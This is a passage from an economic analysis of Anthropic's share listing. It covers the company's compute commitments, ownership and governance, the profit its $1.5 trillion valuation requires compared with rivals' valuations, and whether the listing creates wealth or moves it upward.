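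| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 amendment, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | The total around the November 10 filing, as Singh reports it |

Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure. Rijo says the payments run over about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, a rate of $22 billion a year.

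The $441 billion matters most if demand is weaker than expected, because Anthropic must pay it even if it doesn't need the computers. Its cash would cover a little over half of that amount. Damodaran reports a credit rating of BB+, just below the level that lenders consider safe, but expects the company to argue that it can now raise more money by selling shares.

The commitments reduce Anthropic's value but increase its suppliers'. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, and it has large contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. If Anthropic's customers pay enough, some of their money will reach these suppliers' shareholders, but if they don't, the suppliers and their lenders may lose some of what Anthropic owes them. Google and Nvidia were among the partners that bought the non-voting shares, according to Oreskovic, so the listing included some circular financing.

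### Who owns Anthropic and who controls it

The public sale, including the banks' option, came to about 1.13 billion shares, or 6 percent of all existing and possible shares. The business partners' private purchase added another 2 percent. The investors who put in $65 billion in May have about 6 percent, after dilution from the shares sold since. That leaves about 86 percent for the seven founders, current and former staff, earlier investors, and any charities they have given shares to. Oreskovic reported that the listing would make all seven founders billionaires, along with many employees and early investors.

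The options, promised shares and other securities could become about 5 billion shares, worth some $400 billion at the offer price. Companies use options and promised shares mainly to pay staff, so a good part of this probably belongs to employees. The pay partly rewards work that created value, but part of it is rent, because some of those employees would have worked at Anthropic for much less. The donation matching will also move part of the company's value to charities.

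Owning shares in Anthropic does not give control of it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

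This structure could make the shares worth less than shares in an ordinary company with the same models. Suppose Anthropic spends $5 billion a year on safety research that helps every AI company but earns Anthropic nothing. If investors require a 10 percent return, this spending would lower its market value by $50 billion, even if the research were worth far more than that to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that Anthropic is more willing to bear significant costs for safety than the prospectus suggests.

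### The profit that $1.5 trillion requires

The offer price implies a level of future profit that can be worked out without a detailed forecast. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Ten-year US government bonds paid 5.02 percent on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so 10 percent allows about 5 points for risk. Suppose also that Anthropic pays its shareholders nothing for ten years. Their whole return must then come from the rise in the company's value:

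value needed after ten years = $1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $3.89 trillion

If the company then pays out all its profit, and the profit grows by 3 percent a year, the formula for a growing payment gives

yearly profit needed = $3.89 trillion × (0.10 − 0.03) ≈ $272 billion

Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four, is $261 billion. Anthropic would have to reach that level starting from an operating loss. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need about $907 billion of revenue a year, 13 times its third-quarter rate. Revenue would have to grow 30 percent a year for ten years to get there.

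The assumptions make a large difference:

| Return investors want | Growth after ten years | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | $162 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $195 billion |
| 10% | 3% | $272 billion |
| 12% | 3% | $419 billion |

The $272 billion profit figure may be too low. A company usually has to reinvest some profit to keep growing, and if Anthropic reinvested a fifth of its profit, it would need to earn $340 billion. If Anthropic pays staff with new shares worth 2 percent of the company each year, today's shareholders will own less of it in ten years, and the profit would have to be about a fifth higher. At the December 3 price of $121.04, the original calculation gives almost $400 billion.

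The figure is also an average over possible outcomes. If investors think Anthropic has a one in four chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worth nothing, success would have to mean earning nearly $1.1 trillion a year.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the value implied by the offering price. If he is right, investors who bought at $83 can expect a fair return for the risk, and those who bought at $121 can expect less. New Constructs, an investment research firm, valued the company far lower. Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, doubted that such forecasts mean anything.

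The formula above shows how honest analysts can reach very different valuations. If one expects a yearly profit of $50 billion in ten years instead of $272 billion, the same 10 percent return gives a value today of about $275 billion. Nobody can yet rule out either profit. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would reach $907 billion of revenue in under two years. At half or a tenth of its current growth rate, it would take years longer, and small differences in when growth slows add up to trillions of dollars. Phalippou's doubt is therefore reasonable when applied to any single valuation.

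Damodaran wrote that both optimists and pessimists would call him "hopelessly wrong", and he invited readers to estimate Anthropic's value by assuming a different future for the company. He also distinguishes valuing a company, or estimating the cash it will produce, from pricing it, or comparing it with what people have recently paid for similar companies. He expected investors to price Anthropic, using measures such as a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If they did, the $1.5 trillion may reflect the fashion for AI shares more than anyone's estimate of future profit.

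The required-profit calculation is more reliable than a forecast because it starts from a price people have paid and works out the profit needed for them to earn their return. A reader who thinks $272 billion a year is impossible has a reason to call the shares overpriced, whatever the true forecast may be.

### Rivals that are all priced to win

Damodaran and the economist Bradford Cornell use the term "big market delusion" for a mistake investors make about promising new markets. Investors see that the market will be huge and price each company as though it will win a large share. Each price looks defensible on its own, but together the companies would need more revenue than the market could provide.

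Suppose AI models will eventually bring in $300 billion of profit a year, and one of three equally good companies will win all of it. Each company's expected profit is $100 billion a year. But each company's investors are the people who believe in it most. If they give it a 60 percent chance of winning, they will price it for an expected profit of $180 billion. The expected profits behind the three prices then add up to $540 billion, although nobody expects the companies to earn more than $300 billion in total.

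People who think a company is overpriced usually just don't buy its shares, so their doubts have little effect on its price. This is especially true before the company lists its shares, when outsiders have no easy way to bet against it.

The required-profit formula applies to Anthropic's two best-known rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was heading for a valuation of $852 billion in March. Investors valued SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, at $1.77 trillion when it listed in June.

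| Company | Valuation | Yearly profit needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion | $321 billion |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $272 billion |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $155 billion |
| Total | $4.12 trillion | $748 billion |

The total is nearly three times Nvidia's current yearly profit, and it leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Not all of it has to come from AI models, since SpaceX was worth $800 billion in 2025, before the merger. Anthropic and OpenAI alone would need $427 billion. OpenAI's valuation is nine months old, and its planned 2027 listing will produce a newer one.

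These totals could be justified. Several winners could share the market if it grows large enough, as cloud companies have done, and businesses could pay for AI with money they now spend on wages. But only one of Gahntz's four scenarios supports such valuations, the one in which a few companies charge well above their costs. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If a small lead in building better AI grows into a large one, the rivals can't all win, and at least some of these valuations must be wrong.

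The expected winner can change quickly. OpenAI gained on Anthropic in the third quarter, but Xinhua reported that OpenAI's revenue then stalled in November at a rate of about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below its target, after customers responded weakly to GPT-6.2. AI shares, including Anthropic's, fell on the morning of December 4, when the news came out. A rival's weakness should help Anthropic if the two are competing for a fixed market, so investors may have taken the news as a sign that the whole market would be smaller, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

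### New wealth, or wealth moved upward?

The economics writer Noah Smith sees Anthropic's listing as creating wealth, while Grace Blakeley, a British economics writer and critic of large corporations, sees it as moving wealth upward. The price supports part of each claim.

In the translation example, the newcomer's profit equaled net creation plus others' losses minus others' gains. The same equation holds for a lifetime of profits valued today. Investors had put about $250 billion into Anthropic by the time it listed, so at $1.5 trillion they expected its owners, including staff paid in shares, to receive about $1.25 trillion more than that. Here are three invented futures that would all produce the $1.25 trillion:

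| What happens | Others gain | Others lose | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get most of the benefit | $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $5.25 trillion |
| Owners gain exactly what others lose | $0 | $1.25 trillion | $0 |
| Displaced workers lose heavily | $0.25 trillion | $2 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |

The shares would sell for $83 in each case, because the price depends only on what the owners receive.

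Anthropic's sales support Smith's claim better than its share price does. Customers chose to pay $33.2 billion in nine months although cheaper models were available, so they presumably expected to gain at least that much. By September more than 1,900 of them were paying over $1 million a year, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. Some of that spending could be defensive, like that of the job applicants who each buy an AI tool because the others have one. Sales figures also don't measure what happened to the people whose work the customers stopped buying.

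Blakeley's claim is strongest on who owns the gains. Founders, staff and earlier investors hold most of the company, and the richest tenth of American households own about 87 percent of stocks. If the price is right, a small group has become much richer, but the price doesn't show whether anyone else became poorer as a result. Insiders received little money from the listing itself, since they sold only $2 billion of shares. They could sell more later, and if they sell at prices that turn out to be too high, the savers and index funds that buy from them will bear the loss.

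The share price also leaves out what a failure would cost other people. The Roosevelt Institute worries that, because of the web of financing behind AI, people who own no AI shares would bear some of the risk. If Anthropic couldn't pay the $441 billion it has committed under contracts it can't cancel, its suppliers and their lenders would have to absorb the loss and might cut jobs or lending elsewhere. Stan reports that in October Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a low chance of much larger losses to others would hardly affect the price.

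### Why dividing by 2.2 percent doesn't work

If innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gains from their innovations, as Nordhaus estimated, it is tempting to divide Anthropic's value by that share to find the gain to society:

$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.022 ≈ $68 trillion

That is about twice the yearly output of the United States. The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers measure different things.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent share covers only the combined extra profit of all owners, whereas Anthropic's market value also includes a normal return, the company's cash and any profit it takes from OpenAI or from software firms. Dividing that value by 2.2 percent would count each dollar of profit taken from rivals as $45 of benefit to society. Excluding the $250 billion that investors paid in would reduce the estimated benefit by $11 trillion.

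Dividing by 2.2 percent also assumes that Anthropic will keep the same share as past innovators, but its price may be high because investors expect it to keep much more. Suppose its models will bring society a total gain of $5 trillion. If the owners keep 2.2 percent, they get $110 billion. If they keep 30 percent, they get $1.5 trillion. A rise from $110 billion to $1.5 trillion would reflect only a larger share for the owners, but dividing by 2.2 percent would show society's gain growing from $5 trillion to $68 trillion.

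Other shares give very different answers from the same $1.5 trillion:

| Share of the gain that owners keep | Implied total gain |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | $68 trillion |
| 10% | $15 trillion |
| 30% | $5 trillion |
| 100% | $1.5 trillion |
| 125%, as for the newcomer that charged $9 | $1.2 trillion |

Finding the right row would take evidence about customers, rivals and workers, which a share price doesn't contain. The price also moves far too much to be the starting point. Anthropic's value rose by about $690 billion between November 24 and December 3, and dividing that by 2.2 percent would imply that its models became $31 trillion more valuable to society in nine days.
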